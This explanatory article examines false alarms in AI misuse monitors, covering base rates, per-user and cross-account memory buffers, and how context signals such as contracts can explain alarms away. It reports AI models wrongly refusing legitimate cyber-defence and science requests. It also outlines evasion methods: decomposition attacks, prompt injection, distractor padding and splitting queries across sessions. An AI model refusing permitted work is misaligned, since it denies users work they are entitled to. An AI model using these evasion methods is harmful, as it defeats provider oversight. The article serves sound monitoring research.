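# Reducing False Positives in AI Misuse Monitors with Independent Context Signals

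## Misuse monitors, alarms and base rates

Companies that offer large language models to the public, including OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid uses such as writing malware for an attack, planning fraud or working towards a biological weapon. They enforce these rules in two layers. The first is training the model to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding ways around this. The second is a misuse monitor, a separate system that analyzes how the model is used and gives a suspicion score to a message, session, account or group of accounts. When the score reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

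Misuse monitors sometimes flag people who are doing nothing wrong. People who use a model heavily, or for sensitive work such as security research, receive a disproportionate share of these false alarms. How many alarms are false depends partly on the quality of the monitor and, more than most people expect, on how rare misuse is.

### How a monitor turns a conversation into an alarm

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, University of Oxford, 2026) defines a monitor by its view, cadence and scoring function.

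The view is the part of a conversation that the monitor receives. A simple filter receives only the latest message, while a more elaborate monitor receives everything up to that point. The difference matters when a user spreads a harmful goal over many steps. In a 72-message conversation from the Oxford transcripts, a user has an AI agent draft an email from the IT department to a company's employees, open an email account, send the email, save the replies and log in to the staff portal. Opening an email account is unremarkable on its own, but together the steps amount to password theft.

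The cadence is the set of messages after which the monitor computes a score, such as every message or only the agent's own. The monitor can raise an alarm only at those points, so the cadence limits how early an alarm can come. The scoring function turns the view into a number. In the Oxford experiments, the scoring function is usually another language model, which writes a few sentences of reasoning and then gives a score from 1 to 10. For most models, the researchers averaged five such scores. The monitor raises an alarm at the first message whose score reaches the threshold.

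Providers also track violating or potentially risky use beyond a single conversation. Anthropic warns customers who use its models through the programming interface (API) when violating behaviour across their whole account reaches certain thresholds. OpenAI can run extra checks in response to the content of a single request or a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that its automated systems rate as potentially risky.

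The provider chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more harmless users. Pramod and colleagues note that in practice the provider sets it according to how many false alarms its human reviewers can handle.

### What may follow an alarm

The mildest consequence is a delay while OpenAI runs an additional automated check, then releases or blocks the response. OpenAI tells users that a notice about the delay does not by itself mean they broke the rules. Another common measure is to pass the request to a weaker model. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, monitors routed high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a similar fallback, to Claude Opus 4.8, for biology and cybersecurity. Users of the later Claude Opus 5 can turn off automatic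 switching. Anthropic says a flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or manually sends it to a less capable model.

People can lose access after stronger or repeated signals. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an API customer whose suspicious traffic exceeds defined thresholds can temporarily lose access to the models that OpenAI rates as most capable in cybersecurity. The customer can ask for access back before a seven-day period ends. If the customer has not given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access because of one person. If it has, OpenAI can cut off only that person, after human review and warnings.

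The last step is a ban from the service. In a statement included in NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*, Google says it normally responds to misuse of its Gemini models by first warning the person and then removing their access to that one service, without affecting the rest of their Google account.

### Why most alarms are false

Three rates describe how well a monitor works. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. Recall is the share of misuse cases that raise an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are real misuse. Names differ between fields. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that look for misbehaviour, calls the false positive rate the "false alarm rate" and reports the "miss rate" (one minus recall) instead of recall.

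In this made-up example, a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them misuse the model. The monitor raises an alarm on 80 of those 100 and on 2,980 harmless accounts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless accounts | 2,980 | 996,920 | 999,900 |
| All accounts | 3,060 | 996,940 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 80% and the false positive rate is about 0.3% (2,980 out of 999,900), but only 80 of the 3,060 alarms are for misusers, so precision is 2.6%. The monitor flags about 37 harmless accounts for each misuser it catches.

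The reason is the base rate, the share of all cases that are misuse. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When misuse is rare, $1-\pi$ is nearly 1, so the ratio of real alarms to false ones is close to $r\pi/f$. Here that is $0.8 \times 0.0001 / 0.00298$, or about 0.027. An account with an alarm is about 260 times as likely to be misusing the model as an account drawn at random, but because only one account in 10,000 is misusing it, the probability for an account with an alarm is still only 2.6%.

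Precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall. If the monitor caught all 100 misusers and nothing else changed, precision would rise only to 3.2%. For half of the alarms to be real with recall still at 80%, the monitor could raise no more than 80 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless accounts, a false positive rate of 0.008%.

Psychologists call it the base-rate fallacy when people judge a test by its low false positive rate and ignore the base rate. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in a 2000 paper on intrusion detection. His example was a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false positive rate. If a million people are tested and the test misses nobody who has the disease, it will give 100 correct positives and about 10,000 false ones.

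The problem persisted after his warning. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning intrusion detectors had false positive rates of around one in a hundred, and very few reached one in a thousand. In the illustration above, a rate of one in a hundred would give a precision of 0.8%, and one in a thousand would give 7.4%. The made-up monitor's rate of three in a thousand falls between these, so it is achievable and not unusually high by that field's standards.

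*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes how a team encountered the base rate fallacy in its own work. The researchers had built a detector for malicious commands and ran it to look for false positives, so that they could adjust their models. They found far more than they had expected, and later traced the excess to the base rate. They advise against tuning the false positives away, because a less sensitive detector also misses more real attacks. They recommend having human analysts review the alarms, which is sound advice as long as there are enough analysts.

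### How current monitors perform

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to compare monitors on two kinds of misuse that earlier tests had treated separately. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into innocuous requests, as in the password theft above. In a prompt injection attack, the agent reads a harmful instruction in outside content, such as an email, and follows it as though it came from the user.

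The benchmark holds about 6,200 transcripts. Of these, 1,165 are decomposition conversations, half of them harmless, and another 582 are harmful decomposition conversations with unrelated harmless requests spliced in. A further 2,828 transcripts contain a prompt injection; in 947 of these the agent ignores the malicious instruction, so they count as harmless. In the remaining 1,644, the model refuses. The researchers ran 17 monitor configurations on these transcripts and measured recall at a false positive rate of at most 10%. Fourteen of the configurations are prompted language models, and three use ready-made safety classifiers.

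Within that limit, some monitors detected nearly all attacks. With Google's open model Gemma 4 as the scorer, a monitor that received the whole conversation and rated the agent's latest action had a recall of 94% on decomposition attacks and 99.7% on injections. A second monitor received the same text but rated the intent of the conversation as a whole. It did slightly better on decomposition attacks, at 96%, but failed on injections. Every injection transcript, harmless or not, contains the malicious instruction, and this monitor gave 63% of the harmless ones the top score of 10. Any threshold that raised alarms therefore had a false positive rate of at least 63%.

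Before using these good results, a provider has to adjust them for how common misuse is. A monitor with 94% recall and a 10% false positive rate has 90% precision if harmful and harmless transcripts are equally common, but only 0.09% at the same threshold if misuse is one case in 10,000. Pramod and colleagues decline to report the F1 score, a popular measure that combines precision with recall, because it too depends on how much misuse a benchmark's designers happened to include.

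A limit of 10% is also generous. At 2%, most of the main configurations could meet the limit in only a minority of random splits of the harmless data. The data are also synthetic. The starting points come from earlier benchmarks, but Gemma wrote the completed conversations and simulated the agent's tool results. The figures are useful for comparing monitors, but they give little idea of the rates a provider would see in live traffic.

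The refused conversations are more relevant to harmless users. The researchers made them by cutting harmful decomposition transcripts just before the agent acted and replacing the action with a refusal. Even when the agent refused the first harmful step, the monitors that judge actions raised an alarm on 28 to 48% of the conversations with most scorer models. The monitor that judges the whole conversation did so on 82 to 99%. With nearly every scorer model, it also gave the refusal itself an average score between 8.0 and 9.3, so a message declining a request because it looked like fraud counted as further evidence of fraud.

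Pramod and colleagues treat these alarms as false positives because the agent did no harm. A provider looking for accounts engaged in misuse could fairly disagree, because the user did ask for something harmful, and the researchers concede that such a request is grounds for suspicion. The scores' sensitivity to a conversation's subject and wording also matters for harmless users. For example, a security team that sends colleagues a fake phishing email as a drill shares its subject and wording with a thief sending a real one.

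### What false alarms cost

Anthropic calls the checks on Fable 5 deliberately conservative and acknowledges that benign technical work sometimes triggers them. The deeplearning.ai article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports independent tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18%, but the score fell to 55.56% when safeguard refusals were counted as failures. Most people rarely ask such questions, so the average user would probably meet far fewer refusals, but a working scientist might not.

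The effects can spread beyond the request that caused them. Once an OpenAI account has drawn attention through its volume of risky requests, the extra checks may run for a time on every request it sends to the affected models, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges users for requests to Fable 5 that certain classifiers, such as the one for biology, block before any output. It says its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026.

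Bans do the most damage to an individual, and their error rate is hard to know. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. For the same months in 2025, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) listed 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. Neither percentage is a false positive rate, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaches of its terms of service and for use from unsupported locations, some people with a good case never appeal, and the figures leave out how many harmless accounts the monitors examined.

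False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Suppose one alarm takes 15 minutes to check. The 3,060 alarms in the example then take 765 hours, of which 745 go to harmless accounts. *AutoMonitor-Bench* warns that an excessive false alarm rate can overwhelm human oversight. This harms security as well as convenience, because the 80 real cases are in the same queue. False alarms can also violate privacy, because a stranger may read the work of someone who did nothing wrong.

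Studying the same transcript for longer may not settle whether an alarm is false, since a phishing drill and a phishing attack can read alike. A second source of information, about who the user is or what the work is for, may show which alarms have a harmless explanation, but only if it does not repeat the monitor's mistakes.

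## Why heavy legitimate use sets off alarms

A heavy legitimate user is a harmless user whose volume or subject of work makes alarms likely, such as a developer who runs coding agents all day or a microbiologist who asks mostly about pathogens. Suppose 20,000 of the 999,900 harmless accounts in the made-up example belong to such users.

| Harmless accounts | Number | False alarms | False positive rate |
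|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy legitimate users | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 979,900 | 980 | 0.1% |
| Total | 999,900 | 2,980 | 0.3% |

Heavy users hold 2% of the harmless accounts but trigger 67% of the false alarms. If their false positive rate matched everyone else's, they would trigger about 20 false alarms instead of 2,000, and the monitor's precision would rise from 2.6% to 7.4%.

Even a hundredfold gap in false positives between two groups of harmless users can arise without any defect specific to the monitor. Heavy users send more requests, some monitors store the most suspicious ones, and the users' work can resemble misuse.

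### More requests, more chances of an alarm

Suppose a monitor checks every request separately and wrongly raises an alarm on a share $p$ of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of each other, $n$ harmless requests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 0.01%, or one request in 10,000, the chance grows as follows.

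| Requests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 4.9% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

When the chance of a false alarm is small, it is close to $np$, so doubling the number of requests about doubles the risk. To give the person with 5,000 requests the same 0.5% risk as the person with 50, the provider would need a monitor that wrongly flags one request in a million.

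A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. In the Oxford benchmark, Pramod and colleagues count a harmless conversation as a false positive if any message in it reaches the threshold. Their rates already reflect the greater chance of a false positive in a long conversation, but a person who has many conversations faces that risk in each one.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is usually wrong because one person's requests tend to be about the same things. In an extreme case with the same average rate of 0.01%, one harmless account in 100 has a false-alarm rate of 1% per request and the rest have a rate of zero. After 5,000 requests each, only about 1% of all the accounts have had a false alarm, instead of 39%. Practically all the accounts with the 1% rate have had at least one, and they average 50 each. When errors cluster like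 this, the formula overstates how many harmless people receive an alarm and understates how often the same people receive another.

### A buffer of each user's most suspicious requests

Sending more requests raises the risk of a false alarm even if the monitor discards each request after scoring it. Some monitors keep a record of requests to catch decomposition attacks that run across separate conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this situation called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. A stateful defence uses a person's earlier requests as well as the current one.

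The researchers started from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects that leading models almost never refuse to answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the questions into more dangerous ones. They then kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and weaker models usually got it wrong. This left 50 biology questions and 15 cybersecurity questions. A weak model then split these into innocuous-looking parts, as an attacker would.

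In the detection experiments, parts of the rewritten questions counted as harmful and parts of the original WMDP questions counted as harmless. Because the harmless users in this test also ask about sensitive subjects, they represent heavy legitimate users better than people asking for recipes would.

Checking each request separately worked poorly. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a ready-made safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on the split questions, and 0.76 after the researchers trained it on examples of the attack.

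Their per-user buffer adds a second stage:

1. The trained Llama Guard scores each of the user's requests separately.
2. The monitor keeps the requests with the highest scores, up to 30, and drops the others.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model receives the stored requests, ordered from most to least suspicious, and looks for a pattern of misuse.
4. If it labels the user harmful, the provider denies that user's later requests.

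With Llama-3-70B as the second-stage model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. The trained Llama Guard gained much less in the same role, from 0.76 to 0.79. The buffer is useful when the second-stage model is capable.

It also puts active users at a disadvantage. Two harmless people might ask the same kinds of questions, so that their suspicion scores follow the same distribution. One has sent 30 requests, and the buffer holds all of them, so their average score is at the 50th percentile. The other has sent 400, and the buffer holds only the 30 highest-scoring, whose average is at about the 96th percentile. After 3,000 requests, that average would be above the 99th. The second person's work is no more suspicious than the first's, but the second-stage model receives almost none of their ordinary requests.

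The simulated users in the experiment had made 10 to 400 earlier requests, enough for this selection to matter. But the published AUC pools short and long histories, so it does not show how much worse the results were for long ones.

### Clusters that cross accounts

A per-user buffer works only if the provider can tie requests to one stable account, and an attacker can open several. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a paper with the same lead researcher, deals with attackers who do this. In their attack, a supervising model breaks a hacking task into pieces, describes each piece as ordinary engineering and hands it to a separate agent that never receives the full goal. Their monitor groups similar requests from all accounts and runs on each new request as it arrives:

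1. A standard monitor scores the request, together with the conversation so far, between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers, such that similar texts have similar numbers. The monitor uses these to place the request in the nearest existing cluster, or opens a new cluster if none is close enough.
3. The cluster stores the request and its score in a buffer, which leaves out exact duplicates.
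4. A second language model steps in if the request's own score is high, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from different sessions. For the latter, the highest few scores must add up to more than a set total, and each must be above a minimum.
5. The second model receives the current request with the most suspicious stored ones, and allows or refuses the request.

Most requests never reach the second model, so about 99% of the traffic suffers almost no delay.

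The fourth step lets several moderately suspicious requests together trigger a review. This is necessary for catching divided attacks, because each fragment is only moderately suspicious. But it also means that harmless users can make one another more likely to be reviewed. If ten engineers at a company work together to test a login system from ten accounts, their requests are likely to land in one cluster and look coordinated.

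The second model's instructions offer some protection. Under them, repetition within one session is weaker evidence than similar activity across sessions, and a mention of vulnerabilities is not enough for a refusal. The instructions also state that the policy can block legitimate defensive work. The session rule helps someone who does a day's work in one long conversation, but not someone who opens a new session for every task.

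The researchers hid their attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if it contained any refusal.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
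| 100 times | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Cross-account | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The cross-account monitor's extra memory lets it catch more attacks at the same false positive rate, but its performance drops as harmless traffic grows. To keep recall at 85% with 100 times as much harmless traffic, it has to refuse something in more than 4% of harmless conversations.

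Even the lowest of these rates makes a wrongful refusal likely for a frequent user. If errors are independent, a rate of 1.47% per conversation means a 14% chance of at least one wrongful refusal over 10 conversations and a 77% chance over 100.

The rates may be worse for people who work in security. The harmless traffic consisted of coding-agent and web-browsing tasks and did not emphasize security work. The policy also treated capture-the-flag exercises (hacking puzzles that students and professionals solve for practice) as misuse. Brown and colleagues adopted this rule so they would have realistic attacks to measure, and they say they are not arguing that providers should refuse such exercises.

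Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with access to its scores and clusters. They exposed two weaknesses, one of which caused false alarms because ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and kept counting against later requests. The researchers responded by removing duplicates, sorting the stored requests by suspicion and passing only the top few to the second model.

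This repair should stop many copies of one odd request from triggering reviews, but the request can still rank near the top of a quiet cluster if nothing else there is more suspicious. The paper doesn't report false positive rates from before and after the repair, so it is hard to judge how much the repair helps harmless users.

### Work that resembles an attack

Volume and memory would cause false alarms even if everyone asked the same kinds of questions. Some people's work also makes a single ordinary request more likely to look like misuse. The clearest evidence of this comes from model refusals, which differ from monitor alarms but can go wrong for similar reasons.

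In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in a sanctioned event, so every refusal was a mistake. AI models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

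The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% about analysing malware, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and none about reading logs. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) explains that defenders routinely take apart malware, study exploits and scan their own networks for weaknesses, and that this work can look exactly like offence when seen in a single request.

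Requests with attack-like words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, which implies that only about 5% of requests contained such words and that these requests account for roughly one refusal in eight. This suggests that vocabulary plays a smaller role than the researchers claim when they call it the dominant predictor. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the words, since someone who writes "payload" is probably doing a different task from someone who does not.

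A further analysis in the same paper suggests that refusals depend on a request's meaning rather than its keywords. Classifiers that used embeddings of the requests predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.83, while those that used only attack-like words and claims of authorisation reached 0.57, barely better than chance. Refusals also clustered. Among the ten requests most similar to a refused one, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% among the ten most similar to an accepted one. Such clustering breaks the independence assumption, so a person who gets one wrongful refusal and continues with the same work should expect more.

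Requests that claimed to be legitimate were refused more often. Those that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other authorisation were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those that did not. When the researchers rewrote those requests to remove the claim, the rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers make the same claims, so there is some reason to discount them, but this perversely penalises honest defenders for explaining their work.

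There are several reasons not to apply these percentages to misuse monitors. The models date from 2024. The researchers detected refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, and they give two different accounts of what the 12.2% includes. In the paper, it combines outright refusals with vague, unhelpful answers, but Campbell says it covers only outright refusals. A monitor may also receive a whole conversation, in which the defensive purpose is clearer than in a single request.

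Misuse monitors are often language models, and a mistaken refusal may itself lead to an alarm. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested gave refusal messages high scores. The refused requests in those tests really were harmful, but a defender who is refused by mistake could end up with a similar message in the record.

The effects of subject and volume multiply. In the made-up example, heavy users have a 10% chance of a false alarm and others have a 0.1% chance. Under the exposure formula, volume alone could produce this gap only if heavy users sent about 105 times as many requests. If the subject of their requests makes each one about ten times as likely to raise an alarm, they need to send only about ten times as many.

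### A test with simulated heavy users

Designers can try to build a monitor that tolerates heavy use. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) report success with a monitor for model extraction, in which someone sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. When the suspicion score passes 0.6, their system adds a mention of an obscure topic to its answers instead of blocking the user, to try to get the copier to waste queries on that topic.

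The monitor gives each query a starting score of 0.20. It adds 0.15 if the query is at least eight tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and up to 0.15 for words such as "define" or "explain". It also adds an amount that grows with the number of queries in the session, up to 0.35, so heavy use directly raises the score.

The researchers simulated a medical student, a researcher, a technical support worker and a student preparing for an exam, with 50 to 100 queries per session. None set off the monitor. The exam student came closest, with a 95th-percentile score of 0.57. The attackers averaged 0.86, and their 5th percentile was 0.76.

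In the simulation, the monitor distinguished heavy users from attackers, but the margin was small and depended on session length. Dai and Dong calculate that a harmless user cannot score above 0.57 in a session of 50 queries. With their settings, each further query adds 0.0014. From the 72nd query, a long question with a word such as "explain" can pass 0.6, and from the 179th, any question of eight tokens or more will. The 80- and 100-query sessions must therefore have avoided false alarms because of what the simulated users asked late in the session. A student who revises all day could send more than 179 queries.

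Some of the published results also conflict with the published formula. The formula's maximum score is 0.85, less than the attackers' reported average. The monitor also reportedly detected the attacker at the fifth query, when the formula's score can be at most about 0.51. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the wide gap between attackers and heavy users is weak evidence that such a monitor would avoid flagging heavy users in practice.

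### Fixes that use only the account's own activity

A provider can try to correct for heavy use without learning anything new about the user. The mildest fix is deduplication, which works well when the volume comes from repeated requests, such as a script sending the same one a thousand times, but does little for someone who asks many different questions.

Merging requests that are merely similar would discard useful evidence, because attackers also repeat themselves. During the two months of attacks on the cross-account monitor, Brown and colleagues found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, as well as divided attacks. It caught the jailbreaks because people kept trying variants of the same trick in new sessions.

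Measuring the share of an account's requests that are suspicious seems fairer than counting the suspicious requests. For a harmless user, this share stays near $p$ however many requests they send, so heavy use alone no longer raises the risk of a false alarm.

The trouble is that a misuser can lower the share too. Suppose an account sends $n$ requests, $h$ of them harmful, and the monitor marks each harmful request as suspicious with probability $q$. The expected share of suspicious requests is

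$$p + \frac{h}{n}(q-p).$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero. With ten harmful requests, a $q$ of 50% and a $p$ of 0.01%, the expected share of requests flagged is 25% if the user sends 20 requests in total, but 0.11% if they send 5,000. A harmless person with 50 requests and one false alarm has a share of 2%, so any limit low enough to catch the misuser with 5,000 requests would also catch that person.

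Attackers can exploit this with little skill because harmless requests are easy to write. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, attackers mixed harmful requests with harmless distractors, and the classifiers' precision fell as the proportion of distractors rose. A monitor that kept only the most recent requests, fewer than 100, failed because the distractors pushed the harmful ones out of its memory.

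They designed the per-user buffer to counter this attack. It keeps the most suspicious requests however many harmless ones surround them, so an honest heavy user's thousands of ordinary requests do nothing to offset the ones that look suspicious. The buffer also only partly solved the problem, because enough distractors still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier in the test.

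A more careful correction requires more evidence from active accounts. An account with 5,000 harmless requests should produce 0.5 false alarms on average, so the provider might act only when an account reaches four alarms. The table below gives the chance that the provider acts on an account with 5,000 requests, assuming independent errors and the same $p$ and $q$ as before.

| Account | Acts on one alarm | Acts on four alarms |
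|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 39% | 0.2% |
| 10 harmful requests | 99.9% | 88% |
| 3 harmful requests | 92% | 9% |

This trade-off looks excellent when a misuser makes ten harmful requests. But a misuser who needs only three nearly always escapes detection, and some of the most serious misuse may need only a few answers. Anyone can also qualify for the lenient treatment by sending several thousand harmless requests first.

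Raising the threshold, the score at which an alarm occurs, has a similar drawback. In the extraction study, 1.3% of harmless sessions set off false alarms at a threshold of 0.5, and none did at 0.6. At 0.7, according to Dai and Dong, the first detection came at the 115th query. The attacker's copy then gave the same answer as the original 63.7% of the time, up from 54.1% at 0.6. The figure with no defence was 62.3%, so raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 had made the defence useless.

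The provider could also restart the count with every session, so that long-term customers do not build up suspicion over the years. The extraction monitor works this way, and its designers tested it against an attacker who disguised the queries and split 500 of them over 20 sessions. The defence reduced the copy's agreement with the original by 5.6 percentage points when that attacker used one session, but by only 1.1 points when the queries were split. The designers suggest counting across a whole account instead, but warn that this would need careful calibration to avoid false alarms. An honest customer's count would then grow for as long as the customer stayed.

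These corrections all adjust for the volume of requests but not for their subject. Suppose a malware analyst's legitimate requests each have a 1% chance of raising an alarm. After 5,000 requests, the analyst has raised about 50 alarms, far more than an allowance of four. The provider could raise the allowance for everyone who asks about malware, but an attacker who hides 100 harmful requests among 4,900 ordinary ones, and whom the monitor catches half the time, also raises about 50 alarms. Both accounts have the same number of requests and alarms, and may have the same subject. To treat them differently with any confidence, the provider needs information from outside the requests, such as a verified employer or a contract for the work.

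## What makes a context signal independent

A context signal is information about the user or the work, beyond the monitored activity, that bears on whether an alarm is real. An account is vouched if its context signal indicates legitimate work. A provider suppresses an alarm when it cancels, lowers or postpones the alarm because the account is vouched. Suppression helps only if the context signal is often right about the accounts that the monitor gets wrong. Conditional independence is the usual way to state this requirement.

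### Independence within each group

Two signals are conditionally independent if, among harmless accounts, knowing one tells nothing about the other, and the same is true among misusing accounts. Write $A$ for an alarm, $V$ for vouched, $H$ for harmless and $M$ for misuse. Then

$$P(A,V\mid H)=P(A\mid H)\,P(V\mid H)$$

$$P(A,V\mid M)=P(A\mid M)\,P(V\mid M).$$

Either equation can hold without the other. For example, if the misusers who take over security firms' accounts also launch the most conspicuous attacks, the second equation fails even if the first holds.

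Ordinary independence is the wrong test because it ignores whether accounts are harmless or misusing the model. The table shows a made-up group of 1,000 accounts, with the misuse rate set at 50% to make the effect easy to see.

| | Alarm, vouched | Alarm, not vouched | No alarm, vouched | No alarm, not vouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 60 | 40 | 240 | 160 |
| Misusing | 40 | 360 | 10 | 90 |
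| All | 100 | 400 | 250 | 250 |

Whether or not there is an alarm, 60% of harmless accounts and 10% of misusing accounts are vouched for, so the two signals are conditionally independent given whether the account is misusing. Across all 1,000 accounts, however, 20% of those with an alarm are vouched for, compared with 50% of those without, because accounts with an alarm are more likely to be misusing and misusing accounts are seldom vouched for.

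This happens with any two useful signals that are conditionally independent. With $\pi$, $r$ and $f$ for the base rate, recall and false positive rate as before, and $v_M$ and $v_H$ for the shares of misusing and harmless accounts that are vouched,

$$P(A,V)-P(A)P(V)=\pi(1-\pi)(r-f)(v_M-v_H).$$

If some accounts are harmless and some are not, the right-hand side is zero only when the monitor is useless ($r=f$) or the context signal is useless ($v_M=v_H$). *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (Kim and Pearl, 1983) describes the same pattern in symptoms of a common cause, which are related at first but become independent once the state of the cause is known.

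Medical researchers often combine imperfect tests, and they have found that assuming conditional independence can be badly wrong. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* examined five tests for a bacterial infection. A model that assumed conditional independence predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did.

A provider could run a similar check on accounts whose status it has established, but it would have few misuse cases. If the monitor flags 80 misusers and 10% of misusers are vouched, we would expect 8 of the 80 to be vouched under independence, but the count could easily be anywhere from 3 to 13 by chance alone.

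### A new model, a new method or new evidence

Suppose the transcripts of a phishing drill and a real phishing attack are identical. A system that receives only the transcript has no basis for treating them differently, however capable it is. In general, if a second signal $V$ is computed from the transcript $T$ alone, then

$$P(M\mid T,V)=P(M\mid T).$$

Someone who had already drawn every possible conclusion from the transcript would learn nothing from $V$. Real monitors miss many of those conclusions, so a second reading can still correct mistakes in the first.

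Using a different model may correct an error specific to the first one, but using a different method can help more. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested, for example, detected prompt injections far better when they judged the agent's actions instead of the intent behind the conversation, because the text showed whether the agent had followed the malicious instruction.

The text of a phishing drill may not show that the company ordered it. If a monitor flags the drill as misuse, the provider needs a different source of evidence, such as the company's own records, to correct the error.

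When several monitors read the same transcript, their agreement can look like stronger confirmation than it is. Suppose three monitors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless transcripts. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly flag one in a million harmless transcripts. But if misleading content in the transcripts causes the errors, all three could wrongly flag as many as one in a hundred.

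Researchers who study animal disease face the same problem. *Bayesian accuracy estimates for diagnostic tests to detect tuberculosis* describes testing captive bears by microscopy, bacterial culture and PCR, which detects DNA. The researchers doubted that the tests were independent, because all three look for the same bacteria or their DNA in the same specimen, and they ran a further analysis that allowed for dependence. In *Estimation of Sensitivity and Specificity of Bacteriology, Histopathology and PCR*, a study of tuberculosis in cattle, the researchers also declined to treat culture and PCR as independent, although culture detects live bacteria and PCR detects DNA.

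According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, conditional independence is plausible when tests have different scientific bases or measure different features of the disease. It can fail when healthy people share some other condition that makes similar tests give false positives. For misuse monitors, a job in malware analysis is such a condition, because two classifiers may both react to the analyst's vocabulary even if they are built in quite different ways.

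### Explaining away

A contract can also help more directly, by explaining the alarm. In Kim and Pearl's example, a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes recalls that an earthquake set it off last time, and on the drive home he hears a radio report of an earthquake. A burglary now seems less likely, because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm. Before the neighbour's call, news of an earthquake would not have changed how likely he thought a burglary was.

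The two causes need not exclude each other. In *A Constraint-Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning*, a 1980s paper later put online, Pearl (2013) gives the example of a physician who finds evidence for one disease and then considers others less likely, although the patient could have several.

The same reasoning applies to a burst of exploit-related requests from an account whose owner has a confirmed contract for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. In this invented example, where misuse is more common than in the earlier one, 1,000 of a million accounts misuse the model, 10,000 have such a contract, and misuse is equally common with and without a contract. The chance of a burst is 80% for an account with only misuse or only contracted work, 96% for an account with both, and 0.1% for an account with neither.

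| Accounts | Number | With a burst |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, no contract | 990 | 792 |
| Misuse and contract | 10 | 10 |
| Contract, no misuse | 9,990 | 7,992 |
| Neither | 989,010 | 989 |

The burst raises the probability of misuse from 0.1% to 8.2%. Confirming the contract lowers it to 0.12%. It does not fall further because contract holders in this example are as likely as anyone else to misuse the model.

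If the provider has a complete register of contracts and the account is not in it, the probability rises to 44%. This disadvantages students, hobbyists and independent researchers, who may do similar work without a contract.

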